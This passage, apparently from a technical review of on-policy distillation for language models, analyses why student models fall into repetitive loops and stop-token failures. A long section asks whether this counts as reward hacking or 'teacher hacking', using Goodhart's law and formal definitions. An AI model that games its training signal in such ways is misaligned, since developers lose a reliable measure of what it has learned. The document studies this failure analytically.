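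Better stopping did not reliably improve accuracy, and accuracy can look healthy even when a student has a serious stopping problem. Merging the stop tokens changed competition scores only modestly, and the Llama student stayed near zero with or without it. The Qwen3 student sometimes gained accuracy while its responses ran to the length limit. One of the two graders accepts the last boxed answer, so a student that repeats a correct answer hundreds of times still gets full credit. The other grader looks for an answer in the last 300 characters and is more sensitive to endless continuations.

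Merging stop tokens assumes that they mean the same thing. That holds for a single math answer, but an agent may use one token to finish a message and another to hand over to a tool. Yang and colleagues warn that merging such tokens could change what the agent does.

### Telling a stopping fault from repetition

The repetition rate alone cannot separate the two causes, because a student that cannot stop often ends up in a loop. A better test is to compare the probability each model gives to every stop token at the final position of responses that the student finished naturally before training. If the teacher's total stop probability is high but falls on a different token from the student's, the models' stop tokens are mismatched. If the total is low, the teacher would have continued the text, and merging the stop tokens will not help much.

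*SimpleOPD* describes a teacher of the latter kind, SU-01, which can write more than 100,000 tokens on a hard problem. Its Qwen students had a training limit of 32,000. The teacher's scores repeatedly discouraged the tokens that end the student's reasoning and its final response. Leaving those tokens out of the loss made the students' responses grow more slowly, but truncation still rose sharply later in training.

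Timing and content can also help identify a stop-token mismatch, because it penalises the student's stop token from the first step and the redundant text often begins after a complete answer. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, however, truncation and repetition jumped together after a period of normal training. Yang and colleagues note that those runs did not have the same difference in the models' lists of stop tokens, but the Gemma result shows that the lists alone cannot rule out a mismatch.

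The clearest test of whether a stop-token mismatch affects training is to merge the stop tokens and train again. This would be worth doing for the failing run by Cui and colleagues, who used the same student and teacher models as Yang and colleagues. A mismatch may have contributed to the long responses in that run, along with the high advantages the teacher gave to long, repetitive text.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. The final model was the teacher, and earlier checkpoints were the students. Students from the two later stages assigned substantial probability to the teacher's stop token. Their responses stayed stable without a correction, and merging the tokens made little difference.

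The student taken straight from pretraining gave most of its stop probability to a different token from the teacher's, but gave the teacher's token enough to sample it. Ordinary on-policy distillation switched the student to the teacher's token. Later in the run, its total stop probability fell to nearly zero, and almost every response reached the length limit. This also happened, more gradually, when the researchers merged the stop tokens, so the mismatch cannot explain the late failure. They suspect that ignoring later scores contributes to it, but they have not tested this. These two runs lasted 400 steps. The successful corrections in the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma experiments ran for only 200, so they may have ended too early to show the same failure.

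## Whether students exploit the teacher like a reward model

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means raising a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Cui and colleagues apply the term to the collapse of their Qwen3 student, and Yu and colleagues call the growth of loops "student-induced teacher hacking", but Thinking Machines Lab called reverse KL "unhackable". The label affects which remedy to choose. Stopping earlier or limiting the updates should help if training overuses a signal that was sound at first, but shorter training only delays the damage if the signal was already poor on this student's text.

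### Two conditions for reward hacking

The idea goes back to Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers often train a reward model to score responses, then train a language model to raise that score. The reward model only approximates what they want, and the paper calls it overoptimisation when the language model is trained so far toward the score that it does worse on the true objective.

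*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines this with two conditions. The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and a policy optimised for the proxy must earn a lower true reward than the base policy. In the paper's driving example, the base policy is typical human driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition.

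Without the first condition, any badly chosen reward would count as hacked. In on-policy distillation, the natural base policy is the student before training, and the proxy is the teacher's score. The true reward is the quality of the response, which could mean a correct answer, a readable solution that ends, or both.

### Reverse KL as a reward

The teacher's score can stand in for a reward because reverse KL splits into two familiar parts. At a fixed prefix, let p be the student's next-token probabilities and q the teacher's. Then

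−KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log q − Σ p · log p

The first sum on the right is the average log-probability that the teacher gives to the student's tokens. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the student's entropy. Minimising reverse KL is therefore the same as maximising

average of log q + entropy of p

Cui and colleagues call log q the implicit reward. The teacher advantage is this reward minus the student's log-probability, and the subtraction accounts for the entropy term.

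At a fixed prefix, the entropy term leaves the student nothing to exploit, because it makes the teacher's own distribution the only optimum. In the earlier three-token example, the teacher's probabilities were 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. A student that maximised log q alone would always choose the second token. With the entropy term included, it does best by copying all three probabilities, which brings the total to zero.

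The next table compares the two terms at three kinds of position, using invented probabilities for the first and last.

| Position | Average of log q | Student's entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, both models give two tokens 0.5 each | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Ordinary text, the three-token example | −1.92 | 1.03 | −0.89 |
| Established loop, both models continue with probability 0.999 | −0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |

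The loop has by far the highest reward because its log q is near zero, the maximum. But its total is no better than that of ordinary text on which the models agree. A loop has a higher total than useful work only where the student can't match the teacher, which happens often when the student is much smaller.

The derivation also holds the prefixes fixed. Cui and colleagues do this within each training step and then draw new rollouts, so the student's changes still determine which prefixes the teacher will score it on next.

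### What "unhackable" meant

Thinking Machines Lab described reverse KL as "unhackable", unlike ordinary reward models, in the sense that a low value always means "a high probability of desirable behavior" by the teacher's own standard. The claim is therefore about whether the student agrees with the teacher, not whether the teacher judges well.

By Pinsker's inequality, if the reverse KL over complete responses is K, the student's and teacher's rates of any behaviour differ by at most √(K/2). For example, if K is 0.02 and the teacher loops in 1% of its responses, the student can loop in at most 11%. A student that often loops would have to stop doing so to bring K near zero.

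Training reports usually give the average per token, and that number can be tiny while K is large. In the failing run by Cui and colleagues, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit, against 2.1% of the teacher's. Those two rates alone imply that K is at least

0.994 · log(0.994/0.021) + 0.006 · log(0.006/0.979) ≈ 3.8

A total KL of 3.8, spread over the student's average of 8,160 tokens, is less than 0.0005 per token. Most developers would consider that an excellent match, yet almost every response could run to the length limit. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that the student's and teacher's rates of reaching the limit are within ten percentage points of each other, the average KL would have to be about 0.0000025 per token.

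Thinking Machines Lab also worked under conditions in which the difference rarely appears. All their experiments began with supervised fine-tuning, and the student in the mathematics experiment had trained on 400,000 prompts with responses from a strong reasoning model, so it had already learned to write roughly like the teacher. The student that failed in Cui and colleagues' work was a base model without such fine-tuning.

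### A run that converged and collapsed

Cui and colleagues compared a failing pair, Qwen3-4B teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a successful one, JustRL-1.5B teaching R1-Distill-1.5B. Both runs lasted 100 iterations, and in each iteration the student wrote eight responses to each of 32 problems. The length limit was 8,192 tokens for the first pair and 16,384 for the second. The table gives both pairs' results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

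| Model | Accuracy | Average length | Truncated | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |

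The loss and the average advantage converged as smoothly in the failing run as in the successful one, so a developer watching only those curves would have seen no problem. This rules out an unstable optimiser as the cause of the failure. It is weaker evidence that the student had learned what the teacher favours. The student and teacher agree inside loops, so the loss would fall as loops spread, whatever had caused them.

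Long responses did not dominate the loss in this run either, yet the student still collapsed. Cui and colleagues averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in an 8,160-token response had about one seventh the weight of a token in a 1,180-token response.

Cui and colleagues sorted the initial student's responses into ten groups by average teacher advantage. In the successful pair, responses in the groups with higher advantage were shorter and more accurate. In the failing pair, the higher groups contained more long, truncated and repetitive text, and accuracy stayed close to zero in all ten groups. Two larger teachers, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced a similar pattern.

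In one response from the failing pair's top group, to a problem about a woman's morning walk, the student wrote a few stray characters and then repeated "T 10" 2,043 times, until it hit the length limit. Another response in the group consisted of the meaningless string ".slfwith" on more than 2,000 lines. The teacher would hardly ever write either response, but it ranked both above nearly all the student's attempts at a solution.

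The flat accuracy is less informative than the other trends. The initial student solved only 0.2% of its problems, so a group of 1,000 responses would contain about two correct ones if the teacher's ranking were unrelated to correctness. The ranking shows that the teacher gave high scores to long and repetitive text, but not whether it would have recognised good solutions, because the student wrote almost none.

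The stop-token mismatch that Yang and colleagues found in these two models could have produced part of the same ranking. The −6.7 penalty in the earlier example lowers the average of a 50-token response by 0.13, but a response that reaches the length limit has no stop token and so avoids the penalty.

Cui and colleagues then measured how far the student had moved towards the teacher's ranking. They took the top and bottom tenths of the same fixed responses and tracked the student's negative log-likelihood for each response, which rises as the response becomes less probable. The selection gap is the average rise for the bottom tenth minus the average rise for the top tenth. It reached about 26 in the failing run and 0.07 in the successful one.

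They conclude that the failing student overfitted to responses with high advantage and poor quality. The direction of the gap supports this conclusion, but its size is hard to interpret. The gap can widen because training made the bottom tenth less likely, even if the top tenth became no more likely. The two students also started at very different distances from their teachers. JustRL-1.5B was made by further training the same model the successful student started from, so its scores probably separated the top and bottom tenths far less to begin with.

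### Amplifying what the student already writes

Cui and colleagues describe both outcomes as a single process in which training makes some of the student's existing responses more common. For the successful outcome, they compared how many AIME problems the student could solve before and after training, drawing 256 responses to each of 90 problems. For each problem that only the trained student had solved, they drew another 768 responses from the initial student and checked solutions by hand. This left no problem that only the trained student could solve. The initial student solved 73 problems at least once, and the student trained with JustRL-1.5B solved 65. Training still made correct answers much easier to obtain, raising the success rate on 90.6% of the problems that the initial student could already solve.

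As the researchers acknowledge, the search deliberately gave extra attempts only to the initial student, so the difference between 73 and 65 overstates any loss. The result fits the claim that training amplifies existing behaviour, but it covers only runs of 100 iterations on this kind of problem.

On the failing side, the trained student's responses also had high probability under the initial student. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour was not new. But almost any language model gives a loop high probability once it is under way, so this would be true of loops even if the initial student had never started one. Better evidence is that 4.2% of the initial student's responses were already severely repetitive.

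The same fact weakens a standard protection against reward hacking, a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Such a penalty works best against text that is improbable under the initial model, and a loop is not improbable once it is established. The failing run included this penalty, with a small weight of 0.001.

### Copying a teacher's flaws

A student can also go wrong by matching its teacher too closely. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) define teacher hacking as training in which the student keeps getting closer to the teacher but further from the distribution the teacher approximates.

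In practice nobody can measure the distance to that ideal distribution, so the researchers built a setting in which they could. They used Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, as the oracle and defined its responses as ideal. They fine-tuned an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on a limited set of the oracle's responses. The student then learned only from the teacher, and the researchers measured the student's distance to both the teacher and the oracle on held-out prompts.

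When the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's responses, its distance to the teacher kept falling, but its distance to the oracle fell at first and then rose. In ordinary overfitting, the distance to the teacher would also rise on the held-out prompts. It did rise with a smaller student of 77 million parameters and the 800-million-parameter teacher. Training for only one to three passes avoided the problem.

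The problem also disappeared when new responses replaced the fixed ones, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. This held for summarisation, translation and instruction-following, and for both forward and reverse KL. When the student wrote 10% of the batches, its distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the problem was gone.

Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the protection to diversity. To test this, they kept the number of fixed responses the same but drew them from fewer prompts, with several responses to each. Teacher hacking got worse in summarisation and instruction-following, though not in translation. A student trained on the same responses 50 times can learn their random quirks, which tend to average out when the responses are new each time.

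That protection doesn't extend to loops, because the prefixes cause them. As the student writes more loops, its new samples contain more looping prefixes for the teacher to score, and the teacher makes the same error on each. The student's text can also become less diverse. Cui and colleagues measured how similar the student's responses to the same problem were by counting the character edits needed to turn one into another. The responses became more alike in both runs, and much more so in the failing one. Fresh responses written by the teacher would avoid both problems, as long as the teacher seldom starts a loop itself.

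Loops also had little opportunity to form in the study by Tiapkin and colleagues, because outputs had at most 80 tokens in translation, 128 in summarisation and 256 in instruction-following, and every student had first trained on the oracle's responses. Their finding that student-written data is safe is therefore weak evidence about a base model that writes 8,000 tokens.

The two failures changed the student in opposite directions relative to its teacher. In Tiapkin and colleagues' fixed-data runs, the student came to write more like a flawed teacher. In Cui and colleagues' failing run, the student's average length went from about 1,900 tokens below the teacher's to about 5,100 above it, and the student repeated itself far more often than the teacher, which never did so severely. Comparing the student's responses with the teacher's is enough to see that something is wrong in that run, so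 no oracle is needed.

### How well the label fits

Cui and colleagues' failing run does not clearly meet either condition of the strict definition. The first condition requires the teacher's scores to correlate positively with quality before training. The scores already favoured responses that were worse on length and repetition, and the initial student gave too few correct answers to show whether the scores tracked correctness. The scores are better described as a poor proxy for the quality of this student's text from the start than as a good proxy that training later corrupted.

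The second condition requires the trained student to do worse than the initial one, but its accuracy improved. On AMC23, an easier set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 29.8%. The condition holds only if the true reward also depends on whether a response ends and stays readable. Yu and colleagues report a similar case, in which ordinary on-policy distillation left average accuracy on nine benchmarks unchanged at 6.87% while the average response grew from 13,465 to 22,395 tokens.

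The three collapses that Luo and colleagues recorded look more like the usual pattern of reward-model exploitation, because accuracy rose before it fell. But the drop from the peak does not establish that the student ended up less accurate than it started.

"Exploit" also suggests that the student gains by steering the teacher into loops. Yu and colleagues describe it this way, writing that their student can lower the measured divergence by producing contexts in which the teacher agrees with it. But their token-level update creates no incentive to do this, because it gives a token no credit for later scores. In the earlier invented example, the token that starts a loop scores −5.3 and the 7,000 tokens after it add only −2.1, for a total of −7.4. If 500 tokens of real work on the problem averaged −0.05 each, they would total −25. An update that counted later scores would therefore favour the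 loop. The token-level update uses only the −5.3 to score the token that starts the loop, so it pushes the student away from starting it.

Loops can still spread under token-level training, for instance when the teacher gives a repetition more probability than the student does, or as a side effect of penalties on other tokens. Neither requires a reward for steering. A control experiment by Yu and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained one student only on the 60% of positions where its log-probabilities were closest to the teacher's, which should include most tokens of established loops. Its responses averaged 12,702 tokens, slightly fewer than before training. Another student, trained only on the 20% of positions with the largest mismatch, averaged 29,655. Small mismatches produce small updates, so the first student may have changed very little. But the second result shows that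 responses can become very long without direct training on the tokens where the models agree.

A mismatch between the text the teacher judges well and the text the student writes explains more of these results than exploitation does. It explains why the teacher that never loops still scores loops highly, and why the outcome with JustRL-1.5B was so different. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* gives a related explanation for a failure with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. Qwen3-4B-GRPO was the most capable teacher in the comparison, but it gave much worse guidance than a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with similar training. The paper argues that a teacher's usefulness depends on whether it gives higher average advantages to the student's correct rollouts than to its incorrect ones.

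Li and colleagues found that a teacher's scores can rank correct responses above incorrect ones even though the student does not improve. This seems to contradict both the argument above and the ranking by Cui and colleagues. The apparent contradiction is partly explained by a difference in the failures. Li and colleagues' student, R1-Distill-1.5B, stagnated without collapsing, and the same model had no severe repetition in Cui and colleagues' tests. Good ranking may be necessary but not sufficient for improvement.

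A good overall ranking can also hide a bad top group. Take 1,000 invented responses, of which 300 are correct, 650 are ordinary wrong answers and 50 are loops. Suppose that a correct response outscores an ordinary wrong one in 80% of pairs, but that every loop outscores every correct response. The AUROC is then

(650 × 0.80 + 50 × 0) / 700 ≈ 0.74

which is about what Li and colleagues measured, although the 50 loops fill at least half of the top tenth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that something similar can happen when a measure equals the true goal plus random error. If extreme errors are common enough, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the highest scores. Loops don't need extreme errors to get there. Ordinary text from a weak student averages below zero, so a loop with an average close to zero already ranks near the top.

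If training then makes loops half of all responses and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged, the AUROC falls to about 0.33 and accuracy falls from 30% to 16%. The teacher still scores each kind of response exactly as before. This hypothetical student would meet both conditions for reward hacking, and testing the teacher on the initial student's responses would not have revealed the risk unless the testers had examined the top group separately.

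## Letting the teacher help write the training text

A teacher gives a repetitive loop high scores only after the student has started it. Developers can try to keep such loops out of the rollouts by letting the teacher write part of each response, so that the prefixes stay closer to text on which the teacher's probabilities are reliable. However, the student then gets less practice in continuing from its own mistakes, the practice that on-policy distillation is meant to provide.

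### Mixing the two models' probabilities

Gu and colleagues took this approach in MiniLLM after they saw students, especially small ones, write degenerate text such as repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. In their *teacher-mixed sampling*, each token of the training text comes from a weighted mixture of the two models' distributions. If p is the student's probability for a token, q the teacher's, and α the weight of the teacher, then

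sampling probability = α · q + (1 − α) · p

They set α to 0.2, which amounts to letting the teacher draw one token in five. That value worked reasonably well for all the model sizes they tried, and larger students were less sensitive to the choice of α.

In the GPT-2 test described earlier, leaving out teacher-mixed sampling lowered the Rouge-L score from 24.6 to 20.4, again below plain fine-tuning. Not all the failures were loops. When asked to suggest words for a gap in a sentence, one LLaMA student trained without mixing answered only "We to know". When asked to list a product's attributes from its title, it more or less copied the title.

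These results may overstate how much mixing helps the token-level training that is common today. Unlike token-level training, MiniLLM also credits each token with the scores of later tokens, which rewards students for moving towards loops.

Mixed text no longer shows what the student would write alone, and Gu and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. The weight of a token is the student's probability divided by the mixture's:

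weight = p / [α · q + (1 − α) · p]

A full correction multiplies the weights of all tokens up to the current one. With α at 0.2, each weight can reach 1.25. A hundred such weights multiply to about 5 billion, so a few responses could dominate the update. Gu and colleagues therefore keep only the current token's weight.

The paper presents dropping the earlier weights as a way to reduce variance, but this approximation is probably also what makes the method protective. With the full product of weights, the average update would be exactly the same as for student-written text. Loops would appear less often in the training text but count for more when they did. Without the earlier weights, training favours the prefixes the teacher helped to write.

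### Entering a loop and leaving one

The next table applies a teacher weight of 0.2 to four invented situations. Each probability is for the token that starts or continues the loop.

| Situation | Student | Teacher | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token that starts a loop | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.080 |
| Young loop that the teacher would leave | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Young loop that the teacher favours | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
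| Established loop | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Even when the teacher almost rules out a token, mixing removes only a fifth of its probability. The reduction compounds over consecutive tokens. If the teacher gives almost no probability to five tokens in a row, the student produces all five about a third as often (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Mixing is better at preventing loops than at ending them, because it has no effect once both models give a high probability to continuing the loop. Early in a loop, if the teacher gives continuation a higher probability than the student does, mixing makes the loop slightly more likely to continue.

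Longer responses weaken this protection because they offer more chances to enter a loop. Suppose that at each token the student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a five-token passage in which the teacher gives every token almost no probability, and that completing the passage leads to a loop the student never leaves. Over 500 tokens, close to the 512-token limit in MiniLLM, a student writing alone ends up in a loop in 39% of responses, and mixing reduces this to 15%. Over 8,000 tokens, the figures are 99.97% and 93%. A teacher weight that works for short responses may therefore prevent few loops in a reasoning model's long ones, unless that model starts loops much less often.

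### Corrections that the student would rarely write

Mixing can also add useful text. In the earlier example of a student that should turn back after a mistake, the student gave "Wait" a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gave it 0.40. The mixture draws it with probability 0.088, nearly nine times as often as the student would. When "Wait" is drawn, the prefixes that follow contain it, so the teacher can give feedback on how to continue after it.

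Letting the teacher help write the training text addresses a problem that Jiang and colleagues pointed out. When the student leaves out a correction, the finished rollout never contains the words that should follow it. Their own method, trajectory-refined distillation, also changes the student's trajectory before training on it.

How much the student learns at "Wait" itself depends on the weighting. If training multiplies each drawn token's gradient by its advantage alone, mixing raises the average push towards "Wait" from 0.041 to 0.33. The importance weight of 0.01/0.088, or about 0.11, brings the push back to 0.041. The student still trains on the text after the correction, because MiniLLM drops the importance weights of earlier tokens.

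All of this assumes that the teacher would correct the student's mistake. When the teacher instead treats the mistake as correct, as it did in many of the continuation tests, the text sampled from it extends the faulty argument.

### Replacing tokens that the teacher ranks low

A fixed mixture interferes equally at every token, even where the student needs no help. *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024) lets the teacher intervene only when the student's choice looks implausible. The student proposes five tokens, and the teacher scores all five in one pass. If every token is among the teacher's 25 most likely at its position, the student keeps all five. Otherwise, the student discards the first token that fails the test and everything after it, the teacher samples a replacement for that token, and the student continues from there. The name comes from speculative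 decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its text.

The teacher writes most of the text when the list is short, and the student writes most of it when the list is very long. On the three tasks Xu and colleagues used to test this setting, list lengths from 5 to 50 all beat ordinary on-policy distillation and distillation on reference answers. Shortening the list as the response grew, which would give the teacher more control at later positions, did not beat a constant length of 25.

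The results depend heavily on the student's starting point. The table shows results for a Gemma student with 2 billion parameters and a fine-tuned Gemma teacher with 7 billion. Translation is scored with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, and summarisation with Rouge-L.

| Student | Translation | Summarisation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, before distillation | 44.5 | 11.7 | 0% |
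| + on-policy distillation | 36.1 | 34.1 | 25.3% |
| + speculative distillation | 75.3 | 35.0 | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the task, before distillation | 72.5 | 31.7 | 18.7% |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.6 | 34.8 | 28.8% |
| + speculative distillation | 75.0 | 35.4 | 29.2% |

Ordinary on-policy distillation made the instruction-tuned student worse at translating from Assamese, and letting the teacher replace tokens prevented this. But when the student was first fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, the advantage of replacing tokens shrank from 39 points to 0.4 in translation and from 3.8 to 0.4 in arithmetic. For this pair, the initial fine-tuning provided nearly all the benefit of letting the teacher write. A smaller student, Qwen2-0.5B, kept a somewhat larger advantage over on-policy distillation after the same fine-tuning, at 1.2 points in arithmetic and 2.3 in translation.

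The replacement rate shows the same dependence. In translation, the teacher initially replaced 40.9% of the tokens in the instruction-tuned Gemma student's text, 9.7% after 150 training steps and 5.4% after 1,225. For the fine-tuned student, it replaced only 4.7% at the start and 0.1% at the end. The method therefore shifts automatically from mostly guided text to nearly pure student text, which Xu and colleagues link to results in imitation learning that favour a gradual handover. When they instead switched abruptly from reference answers to student text halfway through the run, the results were much worse, and often worse than using either kind of text throughout.

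Xu and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on each kind of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens in the text.

| Translations written by | Perplexity under the teacher | Perplexity under the student |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 46.8 | 44.0 |
| The student with replacements | 10.8 | 358 |
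| People (reference translations) | 1.57 | 5,606 |

The replacements lower the text's perplexity under the teacher. The drawback is that they raise its perplexity under the student, though it stays far below that of the references. Low perplexity under the teacher does not guarantee good text, since a long, repetitive loop would also have very low perplexity.

In an example from Xu and colleagues, a Qwen2-0.5B student translating a sentence about a long war kept repeating the words "in the past". With replacements, its translation was fluent, though still inaccurate. But the rule does not always block such a phrase. It uses a token's rank and not its probability, so it lets through less likely tokens when the teacher is more certain. For example, the student gives the loop-starting token a probability of 0.10, and the teacher gives it 0.001. If the teacher gives its most likely token 0.98,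 at most 19 others can be as likely as the loop-starting token, which therefore ranks 21st or better and stays in the text.

Once the text is in a loop, replacing the student's tokens could even make the loop harder to leave. Suppose that both models continue the loop with probability 0.99. When the student draws a token that would leave the loop, and that token is not among the teacher's top 25, the software replaces it with a token drawn from the teacher, which also has a 0.99 chance of continuing the loop. If all the student's exit tokens fall outside the teacher's top 25, the chance of leaving the loop at a given token falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

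The choice of loss also affects what the student learns from discarded tokens. Xu and colleagues compare the models' full distributions at each prefix, so the student still learns that the token it proposed was a poor choice. A sampled-token loss uses only the tokens that remain in the text, so it would never penalise a discarded token directly, and the student could go on proposing it.

Having the teacher write also takes more compute, because the teacher no longer only scores finished rollouts. Xu and colleagues estimate that sampling with the teacher's help takes about 1.72 times as much compute as sampling from the student alone, while having the teacher write everything would take 3.5 times as much. They assume a student with 2 billion parameters, a teacher with 7 billion, outputs of 200 tokens and a rejection rate of 10%. By the same formula, if the teacher were ten times the student's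 size, sampling with its help would take about 3.4 times as much compute as student-only sampling.

### Handing over where the models disagree

*SWITCH* (2024) lets the teacher take over where its next-token probabilities differ from the student's. This comparison happens while the response is being generated, so the larger teacher model has to run alongside the student. The students include GPT-2 and OPT models with about 120 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The experiments cover instruction-following, so they do not test the long solutions in which most of the recent collapses occurred.

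A trigger based on disagreement between student and teacher works better at the start of a loop than one based on token rank. If the student restates a sentence with probability 0.10 and the teacher with probability 0.001, and both otherwise move on to the same next step, the reverse KL is 0.37. That is about 900 times the median of 0.0004 that Yu and colleagues measured inside their student's loop. A threshold between these two values would bring in the teacher when the loop starts, even if the token ranks high enough to pass Xu and colleagues' test.

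The trigger fails once the loop has started, because the teacher and student then agree. For the same reason, it misses inherited errors that the teacher has accepted.

### Replaying the teacher's prefixes

The teacher can also write the whole prefix and leave only the next step to the student. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this for agents in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*. Agents work in several turns, reading the result of each action, such as running code or querying a search engine, before taking the next. The researchers record the teacher's complete interactions in advance. In training, the software picks a step from a recording, choosing early steps more often than late ones, and shows the student everything the teacher did and saw up to that point. The student then writes its own action, which the teacher scores without anyone executing it.

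Liao and colleagues use the term *prefix trap* for the conflict between histories that are relevant to the student and histories on which the teacher is reliable. They bound the resulting harm with one term for each side of the conflict. In simplified form, for a single step,

gap ≤ B · D + E

The gap is the difference between the training loss and an ideal loss, which would use the student's own histories and a perfect adviser. B is the largest possible loss, D is the total variation distance (from 0 to 1) between the student's histories and those used in training, and E is the average error from using the teacher in place of the perfect adviser. The proof first changes the histories while keeping the perfect adviser, which moves the average loss by at most B · D. It then replaces the perfect adviser with the teacher, which moves the average loss by at most E.

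Suppose B is 1 and the student's and teacher's histories are 0.3 apart. If the teacher's error is 0.40 on the student's histories and 0.05 on its own, the bound is 0.40 for student histories and 0.35 for teacher histories, so replay looks better. If the teacher's error on student histories is instead 0.10, the bound for student histories falls to 0.10 while the other stays at 0.35, so ordinary on-policy distillation looks better.

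Under this bound, mixing the two kinds of history in a fixed proportion is never better than using the better kind alone, because both terms change linearly with the proportion. Any gain has to come from treating some steps or histories differently from others. This gives some support for sampling early steps more often, since the teacher's and student's histories have had less time to diverge by then. But this is only an upper bound, so lowering it does not guarantee a better student.

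The reported results fit this explanation. Replay was more accurate than ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematical reasoning with Python when the gap between teacher and student was wide. The two methods performed about equally in search tasks, where Liao and colleagues consider the teacher already reliable on the student's histories. Using the teacher's writing also saved computation, since replay made no tool calls while training the student and was at least four times as fast per rollout.

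The gain in mathematics, however, may come from the method's focus on early steps rather than from the teacher's prefixes. Zu and colleagues used no teacher-written text and found that training on only the first fifth of each response beat training on all of it. Replay also gives the student no practice in recovering from its own bad earlier turns, because the teacher wrote all the earlier turns.

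### A teacher's paragraph in the middle of a response

In *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, Chen, Yao and Kong (2026) tested teacher-written text more directly. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote the first paragraph of a solution. The teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, wrote the next paragraph, which the paper calls a *bridge*, and the student finished the response. For comparison, the student also continued the same first paragraph without a bridge.

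The researchers prepared 128 responses of each kind for each of three random seeds and did not replace them during training. Both groups of students trained with reverse KL on student-written tokens, so the teacher's paragraph in the bridged responses served only as context. The table gives averages over the three seeds on 512 mathematics problems, of which the untrained student solved 45.1%. A response counted as correct only if its answer was right and it stopped by itself.

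| Updates | Accuracy with bridges | Accuracy without | At the length limit with bridges | At the length limit without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.8% | 45.5% | 24 | 23 |
| 4 | 49.6% | 48.7% | 41 | 42 |
| 8 | 46.4% | 45.6% | 178 | 189 |

The students gained accuracy and then stopped finishing their answers at nearly the same rate whether or not the teacher had written part of the training text. The main test, chosen in advance, was the difference in accuracy after four updates, which was 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −1.5 to +3.2). In an earlier run with 16 smaller updates, 42 or 43 of 64 responses, depending on the sampling method, reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3 before training. Most of these responses kept correcting themselves with phrases like "Wait, no" rather than repeating the same text exactly.

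The training responses stayed fixed in this collapse, so longer and worse student text could not enter later batches, yet the students still lost the ability to stop. Runaway length therefore does not always require feedback from new rollouts, though such feedback may speed it up. In this case, the teacher's scores on ordinary text from the initial student, or the way training generalises from them, were enough to cause it.

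The experiment is a weak test of heavier teacher intervention. In the first set of runs, the bridge paragraph made up a median of 2.7% of the response tokens, far less than the 20% in MiniLLM or the 40.9% that the teacher initially replaced in speculative distillation. When Chen and colleagues included the bridge in the loss, its gradient was only about 8% as large as the gradient from the student's tokens and pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Applying reverse KL, forward KL or no loss to the bridge accordingly gave accuracies within half a point of each other.

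The bridge also came after the first paragraph whether or not the student had made a mistake. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues moved it to the point in failed responses where the student and teacher disagreed most, which is closer to the trigger in *SWITCH*. In a pilot, training on the teacher's tokens there seemed to improve accuracy, but a replication with rules fixed in advance did not confirm this. Giving those tokens four times the weight changed the direction of the overall gradient by 29 degrees but brought no significant gain.

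Even the improvement after four updates is uncertain. When the researchers moved the initial student's parameters a similar distance in random directions, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, although the confidence interval included zero. In the first set of runs, the three bridged versions scored only 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than these randomly altered models, and those intervals also included zero.

Numerical precision also affects the stopping results. The evaluations ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away most of the small changes made in training. When Chen and colleagues evaluated models from the replication in 32-bit arithmetic, models trained for only four updates often ran to the length limit. The collapse may therefore begin earlier than the table shows.

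They also trained for 100 steps on newly written responses, tried four repairs, and tried a teacher whose typical response length matched the student's. No variant met their criteria for both stable stopping and better accuracy.

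## Filtering out unreliable responses and positions

Developers can also leave the student's text as it is and ignore the teacher's scores on parts of it. The student still writes every rollout alone, so it keeps meeting its own mistakes. The software multiplies the loss at each position by a mask, m(t), which is 1 for positions that count and 0 for the rest. In the simplest version,

filtered loss = Σ m(t) · loss(t) / Σ m(t)

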